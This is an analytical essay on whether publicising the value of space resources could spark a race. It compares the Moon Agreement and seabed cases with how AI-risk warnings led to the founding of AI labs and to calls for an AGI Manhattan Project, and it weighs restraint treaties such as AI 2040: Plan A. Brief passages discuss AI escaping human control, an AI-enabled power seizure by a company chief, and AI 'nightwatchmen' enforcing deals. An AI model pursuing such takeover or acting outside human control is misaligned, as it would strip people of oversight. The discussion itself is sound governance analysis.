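The General Assembly approved the Moon Agreement unanimously in December 1979, as *Editor's Notes* in the magazine Reason reported with some dismay. Article 11 went further than the Outer Space Treaty by making the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and the same rule applied to the other planets and the asteroids. Members of the agreement also promised to set up an international system to manage mining and share the benefits fairly, but only once mining was about to become feasible.

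That delay was partly sensible, because nobody in 1979 knew what lunar mining would look like. But it also meant anyone who hoped to mine the Moon had to accept an authority whose powers and charges were still unknown.

The best-organised opponents belonged to the L-5 Society of Tucson, Arizona, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a spacecraft can stay without drifting away. They valued space as highly as almost anyone in 1979 and hoped to live there in large settlements built with material from the Moon, following the ideas of the physicist Gerard O'Neill.

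The society hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, who had represented the mining company Kennecott Copper during the seabed negotiations, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). That September, before the General Assembly voted on the agreement, Ratiner warned a congressional subcommittee about it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). In October Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose it. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* described both as liberals, so opposition wasn't confined to the right.

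Larger organisations also opposed the Moon Agreement. United Technologies, a conglomerate that made aircraft engines and helicopters, took out newspaper advertisements against "socializing the moon", as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. Sheffield (1980), then president of the American Astronautical Society, argued in *AAS Against Lunar Agreement* that the agreement would in effect reserve all development beyond Earth for governments and international organisations. The agreement does not ban private development, but it gave private investors no assurance that the future system would let them keep a profit.

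President Carter ordered a review. *Moon Treaty Update* (1980), in the society's own magazine, L5 News, reported that by March 1980 five members of the Foreign Relations Committee had expressed serious reservations and no member of Congress had come out in favour. *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), also in L5 News, reported that the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate hearing in July that there was no chance of the United States signing that year. In mid-1980 O'Neill's research institute, SSI (1980), counted only two signatures, from France and Chile. Fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement today, and they do not include Russia, China or the United States, which never signed.

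The L-5 Society probably doesn't deserve all the credit for keeping the United States out of the Moon Agreement. Much of the evidence for its influence comes from its own magazine, although L5 News (1982) also mentioned that United Technologies and the aerospace industry's trade association had opposed the agreement. The seabed negotiations had already made Congress suspicious of the common heritage principle. The Soviet Union also stayed out, and the Society is very unlikely to have been the reason.

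The campaign is still a problem for the hope that explaining the stakes will build support for restraint. The L-5 Society hired a lobbyist because its members took mining the Moon seriously, and a vague promise to share the prize looked to them like a threat to the whole project. Convincing more people of the cosmic stakes could therefore create opponents of restraint as well as supporters, even if none of those opponents wants to race another country.

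### Comparing the two

| | Deep seabed | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Who promoted the riches | Mero and then Pardo, who wanted to share them | Mainly people who wanted to settle space |
| Who heard | Every government at the UN | Space enthusiasts, aerospace companies and Congress |
| When anyone could act | At once for oil and fish, but still not profitably for nodules | Not yet |
| Restraint | A treaty that most countries have joined, without the United States | A treaty that no major space power has joined |
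| Grabbing | 200-mile zones and, since 2025, American steps towards mining alone | No territorial claims, but several national laws on owning what companies extract |

In both cases, what countries could do mattered more than publicity. Countries claimed the waters where they could already fish and drill, and agreed to restraint in the deep ocean, where they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Enthusiasts had spent years describing the Moon's value, but nobody seized it because nobody could do anything with it. This is mildly reassuring for an advocate who speaks early, but it also means that neither case shows whether countries would keep an agreement like this once breaking it became profitable.

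The seabed also shows that a rush for resources doesn't have to end in disaster. Apart from some clashes over fishing, coastal states divided more than a third of the ocean without a major war, and the 1982 convention turned their claims into law. The result was unfair to countries without a coast, but it has been stable. The solar system might be harder to divide peacefully, because it has no coastlines to base claims on and a large enough share could give one country power over all the others.

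Two cases can't settle how often publicity causes a race. They are well known because somebody made a public appeal and a treaty followed, so they leave out appeals that everyone ignored and resources that countries took quietly. They also aren't independent, because the Moon Agreement took its central phrase from the seabed negotiations, and its opponents' lobbyist came from those negotiations too. Nobody can test whether the 200-mile zones would have spread more slowly in the 1970s without Pardo's speech.

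The biggest difference between the seabed and space is how fast industry could grow. Governments took fifteen years after Pardo's speech to agree on a convention and another twelve to bring in most of the industrialised countries. They had that much time because seabed mining never started. If transformative AI made self-replicating industry possible at the start of similar negotiations over space, and that industry doubled every year, it would be about 33,000 times larger by the time a convention was ready fifteen years later.

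## What warnings about dangerous technology did to those who heard them

Coastal states were claiming the sea long before Pardo's speech, and nobody could mine the deep ocean even after it, so it had little chance of starting a race. A warning could do more harm if it reached people able to act on it, and AI is the best-documented example. Researchers spent years warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some of the people who took them most seriously founded companies to build it.

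### A letter on a stolen computer

A smaller case shows how a warning can direct attention. The night before Kabul fell in November 2001, someone stole two computers from al-Qaeda's central office. The reporter Alan Cullison bought them for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004), and found that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one.

In April 1999, Zawahiri wrote to the group's military commander about a class of weapons, saying that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" (from a book by Peter Bergen, quoted in 911plus). The West had drawn their attention by repeatedly worrying aloud that the weapons were easy to make.

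Zawahiri can hardly have meant this literally, because another group's attack with such a weapon in 1995 made headlines around the world. More likely he knew of the weapons but had not thought them worth pursuing, which makes the warnings an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda did start a small programme, but the invasion of Afghanistan broke it up before the group had carried out any attack with these weapons. The letter is only one man's explanation, and he may have enjoyed the irony. Still, the claim that the weapons were easy to make interested him, and Stone hesitated to publish the same kind of claim about Dyson swarms.

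### Why OpenAI began

Bostrom catalogued information hazards in 2011. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that AI far more capable than people might escape human control, and that the first project to build it could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Readers therefore got both a warning and a claim that being first could bring an advantage, as they would from an argument about the cosmic stakes.

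Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. In January 2015 he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, where researchers and company founders discussed the risks of AI, and then gave $10 million for safety research. A few weeks later Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book on his blog and called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

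On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost definitely wasn't. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court records.

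Altman didn't mention Bostrom in that email, and the only reason he gave for acting was Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. But he would hardly have begun by asking whether anyone could stop AI if he hadn't taken the warnings seriously. The warnings also affected the plan for the new lab. In an email that November, which OpenAI has since published, Altman promised Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders announced OpenAI a month later.

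These emails are public because Musk is suing Altman for allegedly betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, a case that went to trial in April 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). Both sides have had reasons to publicise emails that suit them. Altman gave a more direct account in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning that AI could kill everyone, had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. He may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

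Someone would probably have challenged Google even without these warnings. Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and companies were already competing for the best researchers. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI. But without the warnings, the challenger would more likely have been an ordinary company, and it might have started later or aimed for something less than general AI. The warnings seem to have given OpenAI's founders a reason to hurry, and they probably also led Musk to fund it.

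### Fear of the wrong owner

The founders worried a great deal about who would control AI. According to a PC Gamer writer who read the case documents, Musk's early fears were in particular about which company or person might end up with it. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that the lab's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work people can). They shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that could let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a non-profit.

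Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Dario and Daniela Amodei left the company at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, intending to emphasize safety more. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that same month he incorporated an AI company, xAI. Several of these people also had commercial motives, and Anthropic and xAI might have existed in some form anyway. But a founder who believes that AI is dangerous and that a rival can't be trusted with it has a good reason to start a company.

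An argument that one actor could take most of the solar system would invite the same response as warnings about AI. It gives each listener a reason to fear a particular rival, and founders of AI companies found it easier to compete with the rival than to set limits that bind everyone. Musk is an important part of the audience for both arguments. He has heard that AI could be disastrous in the wrong hands, and he has responded twice by helping to start an AI lab, the second of which is now part of SpaceX.

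### From an essay to a Manhattan Project

Governments took up the subject later. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He extrapolated from trends in AI progress to argue that AGI was a few years away and that AI much smarter than people would follow soon after. Once that happened, he thought, a lead of a few months could decide a war.

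In *The Project*, the essay's section on governments, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He wanted the government to protect the technology from Chinese spies and to keep any one chief executive from controlling it alone. He also wanted a lead over China large enough to leave time for safety work, and an American-led regime to stop dangerous AI from spreading. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but he also called the project the only sane option, and officials who believe that a race is inevitable have little reason to try to prevent it.

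The essay spread quickly among policymakers and national security officials, according to Fortune (2025). An AI governance expert told the magazine that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom" inside the leading labs and packaged it well. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, also describes the idea as widely discussed in Silicon Valley for years before the essay took it mainstream. Aschenbrenner, however, writes that most of his San Francisco friends had never considered the possibility. Few officials had probably given it much thought, so the essay could change what they paid attention to even if it contained little that was new to the labs.

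That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asks Congress to fund long contracts with AI and data-centre companies and to give the project's supplies the military's highest priority.

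There is little direct evidence that the essay caused the recommendation. The timing fits, and the essay was circulating so widely in Washington that it would be surprising if nobody at the commission had come across it. But the recommendation has no footnote, and the endnotes to the chapter's section on AI never cite Aschenbrenner. The phrase "Manhattan Project" doesn't show that the commission borrowed from him either, since Altman had used it in his email nine years earlier.

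Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He argued that they should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. He didn't mention the essay in the interview. In February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, the commission had held a hearing on competition with China in AI and other emerging technologies (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024).

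The commission would therefore probably have asked for a large AI programme anyway. The essay may have changed the goal from AI in general to AGI, and made a government body more willing to state that goal openly. If the commission did borrow from Aschenbrenner, it borrowed selectively. He spent pages on the danger of losing control of AI and the need for a regime to contain it, while the actions the commission spelled out for Congress were about money, contracts and supplies.

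Kuiken also said it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover" and cited the space race and the Apollo programme as models. Someone who already reasons this way about AI would need little persuading that the United States should also be first to claim the solar system.

### Demonstrations persuaded governments more than essays did

Aschenbrenner's history of the atomic bomb suggests that warnings alone rarely move a government. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Officials responded by setting up a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. The full-scale effort to build a bomb began only in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that one would work and the American committee had ignored their report for months.

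China's turn to AI also followed a demonstration. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go. According to the commission, Chinese commentators call this the country's "Sputnik moment". Two months after the match, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan must have been in preparation before then, so AlphaGo can't have been the only cause, but no Western essay seems to have had a comparable effect. In late 2022, ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry.

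DeepMind and OpenAI built those two systems, and both labs owed something to people worried about AI. If the warnings helped start a competition between states, they probably did so mainly through the companies, whose products impressed governments far more than the original arguments had. The same could happen in space if a founder who believed in the cosmic stakes built a working factory on the Moon, because Beijing could respond to the factory without having read the argument.

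### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted to give people something concrete to disagree with, and hoped a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including US vice president JD Vance.

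Vance brought it up himself in May 2025 and said he was worried, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The blogger thezvi, in *AI #117*, called Vance's thoughts on AI remarkably good. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He had accepted much of the warning and still saw the problem as an assurance game in which he couldn't trust China. He also said that the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI that the American government could not, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026).

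*AI 2027* didn't persuade Vance to support an AI race. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. There is also little sign that it restrained him. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) describes him as still uneasy about some uses of the technology, while the administration he serves in continues to push for deregulation and data centres.

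A reader can believe only half of a warning. In *AI 2027* the race leads to disaster, so anyone who believed the whole story should be less keen to race. But an official can find the speed of progress convincing and the ending far-fetched. Officials who hear about the cosmic stakes could likewise believe in the prize and the first-mover advantage but dismiss the idea that a race would go badly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to slow down.

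### What the same warnings did for safety

The warnings also did a lot of good. Musk's $10 million paid for one of the first large rounds of grants for AI safety research, a subject very few people worked on in 2014. The leading AI companies now all have safety teams, although these can be fragile. OpenAI created one in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence and dissolved it the next year, after both of the team's leaders left.

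Governments acted too. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the most capable models. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, three days before the commission called for a race, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union and California have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to assess or disclose serious risks. None of these measures limits how capable companies may make their AI systems.

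Some of this would have happened without the warnings. The EU proposed its AI law in 2021, mainly because of concerns about safety and fundamental rights in ordinary uses of AI, and ChatGPT would have prompted some regulation too. But it's hard to see why a government would test models for catastrophic risks if nobody had argued that such risks existed. Companies had a commercial reason to build AI with or without Bostrom, but hardly anyone had one to study how to control it. So the warnings probably made more difference to safety research than to whether there was a race.

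The warnings might still have done more harm than good. If they brought powerful AI forward by a year or two, the lost time could turn out to be worth more than the early safety research. Fortune reports that many safety researchers feel Aschenbrenner turned their case for caution into a sales pitch. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired Aschenbrenner's essay but worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at any cost would use it, whatever Aschenbrenner believed. Nobody can tell whether the warnings did more harm than good until it is clearer whether the safety research works.

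The order of events is easier to judge. The people who could build AI responded long before the governments that could restrain them, which should worry anyone planning a similar campaign about space. OpenAI's founders announced their lab 17 months after *Superintelligence* came out. The Bletchley summit took place more than nine years after the book, and only once ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do.

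### Builders of AI could start at once

Altman's 2015 plan needed computers, money and a few dozen good researchers, whom he expected to attract with "startup-like compensation". OpenAI could make progress within months and eventually sell what it built. Aschenbrenner profited even faster. At about the same time as he published his essay, he launched a hedge fund to invest in companies likely to benefit from AI, and by October 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), but by then it had shown how quickly someone could make money from a warning.

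Someone who becomes convinced of the cosmic stakes today can't start dismantling Mercury. Self-replicating industry doesn't exist, and there is no market for most of the Sun's energy. Unless transformative AI arrived first, a founder would have to pay for decades of work before getting any return from distant resources. In that respect space is more like the deep seabed than like AI, and governments may have longer to respond.

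But some steps towards claiming space are possible now, and several are already profitable. A company can build rockets, apply for orbits or put data centres in space. It can also try to build transformative AI sooner. A founder or official who responded to the cosmic stakes by speeding up AI would not need to wait for technology that can reach the asteroids, and could join the competition already under way.

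## What publicity could do for early restraint agreements

A government that hears about the cosmic stakes could negotiate instead of racing, but only if it takes the subject seriously. Staying silent about the stakes therefore means giving up the possible benefits of an early restraint agreement. The size of those benefits depends on what governments could agree to and whether the strongest would sign and comply.

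### What governments could agree to

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed several forms of restraint agreement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025, and MacAskill discussed them again that August in *How to Make the Future Better*. The strictest would ban owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources. A milder one would require approval from the United Nations or another multilateral body before anyone claimed or used them. Governments could also rely on non-binding accords or widely shared norms. Any of these could apply to launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or other stars.

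Some early restraint wouldn't need a new treaty. The United States could set a precedent through its own decisions, and lawyers could settle what the Outer Space Treaty already forbids. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pushing for a shared reading of the treaty under which "seizers keepers" grabs are clearly illegal. He also wants someone to work out a good alternative in advance, in case the resources become too valuable for that rule to hold.

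Another proposal is for any new space law or treaty to include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. The clause could also limit such travel to verified scientific purposes. Nobody is about to send a settlement to another star, so signatories would give up nothing today, and MacAskill thinks an advocate could get the clause included without much pushback.

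Restraint could also start later, at an agreed trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion (AI research that rapidly speeds itself up) and the point where the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A government that thinks neither will ever happen would expect to give up little by signing.

The 1 percent trigger needs a better definition, though. The space economy was valued at $600 billion in 2024, about half a percent of world output, and most of that came from satellites and the services that use them. One more doubling relative to Earth's economy would set off the trigger before anyone had mined an asteroid. If self-replicating industry made it double every year, the space economy would grow from 1 percent of the size of Earth's present economy to matching it in under seven years. Governments took fifteen years to agree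 on the seabed, so they would need to write the rules for space before the trigger went off. A trigger based on power collected or material mined in space would follow the danger more closely.

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless governments renew them. His example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed only interim agreements at first. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

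### Getting the subject onto the table

MacAskill observed that governments mostly dismiss rapid expansion into space. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement similarly said that superintelligence sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate. A diplomat can't trade a concession today for a share of something the other side regards as science fiction.

Publicity might help even if it convinces few people at first. MacAskill thinks some public discussion of how to handle large-scale uses of space could set the defaults for when countries and companies negotiate later. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it.

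The plan has to be ready early because treaties take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent AI would speed that up much. They expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. With 2027 a month away, the UN working group on space resources is still moving slowly, so advocates may have more time than that forecast implied to get a clause into the next agreement. Missing that chance could have lasting consequences, since the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

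### A sure share or a gamble

Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of all of it.

For a government that valued every asteroid equally, the sure share and the gamble would be worth exactly the same. The argument works only if the first 20 percent matters more than the rest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the winner of a contest would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth as much to it as the last. At even odds the gamble is worth

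½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100

or as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting everything equally would give each side 5,000, which is fifty times better.

On the same assumptions, a country whose chance of winning is *p* should accept any guaranteed amount above 10,000^*p* units. This gives the following bargaining range:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
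|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

Even a country that was 90 percent sure of winning would do well to accept half. Above 90 percent, though, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks quickly, and the odds tend to grow more lopsided over time as it becomes clearer who is ahead. Forethought therefore concludes that waiting to learn more is harmful in expectation.

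Publicity could help governments reach an early restraint agreement, which is probably the best reason to raise the subject soon. Both sides would have to understand that one of them would dominate without a deal, and roughly agree on each side's odds. A government that has never considered the stakes can't do either, and one that learns of them only when it is about to win has little reason to negotiate.

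The table makes the deal look much too attractive, however, because on a logarithmic scale, losing a few percent looks trivial for a country that already has thousands of units. A government that values a share in proportion to the share's size would want 90 percent if it had a 90 percent chance of winning, and its rival might see accepting the remaining 10 percent as surrender. Governments often care about relative power in this way, so the true bargaining range is surely narrower than it appears in the table.

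### Making a grab illegal and easier to notice

An agreement could be useful even if no court could enforce it. If taking the asteroids clearly broke international law, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. At present, a company could say it was only extracting resources, and governments would spend the first critical years arguing about whether Article II applied.

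In the earlier assurance game, a country had to be 83 percent sure that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. If the threat of intervention cut the payoff from claiming space alone from 45 to 20, the country would need to be only about 45 percent sure.

Publicity could also prevent a monopoly in space by making it likelier that someone recognises an attempt to gain one and warns others while competitors can still catch up. Satellites and telescopes would detect a large project in space, but an official who had never heard of self-replicating industry might not see why the first factory on an asteroid mattered. If industry in space doubles every year, a rival that recognises the project after six months is still close behind, but one that takes three years faces a leader with eight times as much industry.

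This protection weakens as growth speeds up. With monthly doublings, even a six-month delay would leave the alerted rival relying on law or force. Knowing which early signs to look for would also help, but that depends more on trained analysts than on a worried public.

Watching each other could also make cooperation stable. MacAskill argues that countries could hardly hide a sudden industrial acceleration from each other, so they would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each answers a grab by grabbing in every later round. A country that cheats then gets 80 once and 30 in each later round, instead of 50 every round. It gains nothing by cheating if it values each round at least 60 percent as much as the one before.

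Each round lasts about as long as it takes to notice a violation and respond, so better monitoring makes cheating less attractive. Forethought adds the condition that no single violation can be decisive, since a country that could win the whole solar system before anyone reacted would face no later rounds.

### What *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes

The most detailed public proposal for an agreement of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Most of the plan is about AI. In it, the United States and China locate nearly all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and don't build superintelligence until 2040.

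The plan also covers industry, and its reason for doing so applies equally to space. *Introducing Plan A* points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America would pull ahead by a factor of nine in ten years and could easily crush China. The two governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that everyone can monitor. According to the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, countries also cap their growth at one doubling a year.

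An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the cosmic stakes. Alexander, who wrote some of the material, says it was left out of the main text for fear that auctions for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. Broadly, the proposal would give people everywhere claims to space resources, which they could later sell. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within reach, so an equal division would give everyone roughly one.

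*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on LessWrong, describes some of the safeguards. The supplement suggests a waiting period before people can sell, and possibly releasing only 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. It also suggests that every probe might carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman" to stop settlers from seizing others' property far from Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea and adds bans on destroying the universe and on creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

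The LessWrong post objects that this would make existing inequality permanent. If people can sell their claims, those who are rich when transformative AI arrives can buy up other people's galaxies. Post-Soviet Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and most citizens sold theirs cheaply to a few insiders. According to the post, the stakes would be higher in space because resources could extend people's lives. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

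A commenter on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, doubted that the rich could buy so much. If everyone suddenly owned a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the commenter argued, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that sellers know what they have, and most Russians did not.

As a remedy, the critic suggested that governments could forbid people from selling their claims, or could hand out only the nearest resources now and leave each more distant shell to a later process. Another reader replied that people could break the later rounds by cloning themselves, and the critic suggested counting clones as one person. The critic would still count Plan A's future among the best 5 percent of likely outcomes.

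This dispute matters for publicity because announcing a rule for dividing space can itself start a scramble. The supplement warns that if people expect the future to go to whoever has the most bargaining power, they will compete for position instead of cooperating. The critic says the same about wealth. Coastal states likewise had a reason to claim their 200-mile zones before the law of the sea was final. People would have much less to gain from claiming space early if everyone were due an equal share that nobody could sell.

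### Why would the leader sign?

The United States may soon have about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. If its leaders took that to mean they had a 99 percent chance of winning, the table suggests they would want at least 91 percent of the resources, even under its generous assumptions. Other countries might accept this in theory, but an agreement on those terms would hardly count as restraint.

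Launch capacity alone doesn't determine a country's chance of winning, though, because rivals could attack launch sites, and AI could decide the contest on Earth before rockets mattered. MacAskill also argues that resources would be so abundant that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of them to an 80 percent chance of getting them all.

The American lead in space belongs mostly to SpaceX, and Americans have their own reasons not to let one company or president control most of the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that almost everyone in the country might agree today that no tiny group should take complete control, but that those who stand to gain will resist once they realize they could be in that group. It could therefore be easier to pass a domestic limit on how much one owner may take now than to agree a treaty with China, which could come later.

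Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. He mentioned the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a case in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal.

American policy is currently moving away from restraint. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) attributes SpaceX's dominance to a long American push to deregulate space. In July 2026 the FCC took up an order meant to support large-scale commercial operations. According to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House science committee asked the FCC to wait because they thought it might be exceeding its legal authority. Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, endorsed the order as good for competitiveness and national security.

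So members of both parties are willing to challenge a space regulator over who makes the rules, but they aren't disputing how much anyone may take. An advocate could try to raise that question too. This administration seems unlikely to agree to a ban, but a restriction that takes effect only at a threshold it doesn't expect to be reached, or a clause about other stars, would require very little of it.

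### Would the agreement hold?

Alexander gives two discouraging precedents. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was in trouble from 2023 because of the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that its own proposal, or something like it, will happen.

A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks states would hesitate to sign the plan. Countries would vote on which AI training practices to allow, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic argues that real agreements are supposed to limit the use of brute force, while this one would only give those who use it better information.

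Forethought suggests several ways to enforce a deal. Two powers could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations before they became large. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owners, or set up a joint force to police the deal. Nobody has tested enforcement by AI, and Forethought admits that leaders might find it too strange to trust, but Forethought is more hopeful than not. Others think a deal could fail even if states kept it. *On Owning Galaxies* describes a scenario in which an AI company's chief executive uses the technology to take everything, and neither the company's board nor the government can prevent it.

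An agreement that lasts for a while and then collapses could be worse than none. Kokotajlo worries about this with AI, because computing power would keep growing during a pause and a resumed race would go much faster. In space, if rockets and robots improved during a ten-year moratorium, industry might double every three months when it ended instead of every year, and the same head start would then give a much larger advantage. For AI, Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. For space, governments would have to limit preparations, such as stockpiling launchers and mining robots, as well as the mining itself.

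### Deciding too early

Dividing the solar system would make a decision that a moratorium would postpone, and people signing before an intelligence explosion would know very little about what they were giving up or what they would later think was right. A nightwatchman might enforce a badly written code for billions of years. Sharing space with China could also give an autocracy permanent power over enormous numbers of future people.

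Forethought proposes safeguards against early mistakes, such as capping the share of future resources that anyone can trade away and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise at the time. It still favours enabling some early deals, particularly between great powers. In response to the worry about autocracy, it argues that a single victor might also be an autocrat, with nobody left outside its control, whereas two systems would let people compare them and perhaps give them a way out.

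Governments can also make the deal temporary, which limits the harm if its terms prove unwise. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth, and the review may be why states were willing to sign. But an expiry date reduces the benefit of agreeing early, because a country that expects to be stronger by then can wait for better terms, and both sides may race as the date approaches.

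Staying quiet about the stakes doesn't prevent lock-in either. Without an agreement, whoever reaches resources in space first will probably keep them, and that could be just as permanent as a bad treaty. The safest early agreement would delay claims and decide as little as possible about who eventually owns what.

### How many people need to know

Most of the early gains depend on a small number of people. Diplomats and space lawyers could draft the clause on other stars, define the triggers and argue for a clearer reading of the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the community of experts to convince is fairly small because the subject gets little attention. A commenter on the *Space governance problem profile* thought that influencing SpaceX, or a few similar companies, could do more than shaping European rules on space resources. Even a bargain between the United States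 and China would mainly need their leaders and, as Kokotajlo imagines for a deal on AI, hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

Wide publicity could even harm the clause on other stars. MacAskill expects little opposition to it largely because nobody has noticed it, and the campaign against the Moon Agreement shows that enthusiasts and companies can organize against such terms once they do notice. But a clause adopted without public attention will also have few defenders when it starts to cost somebody money.

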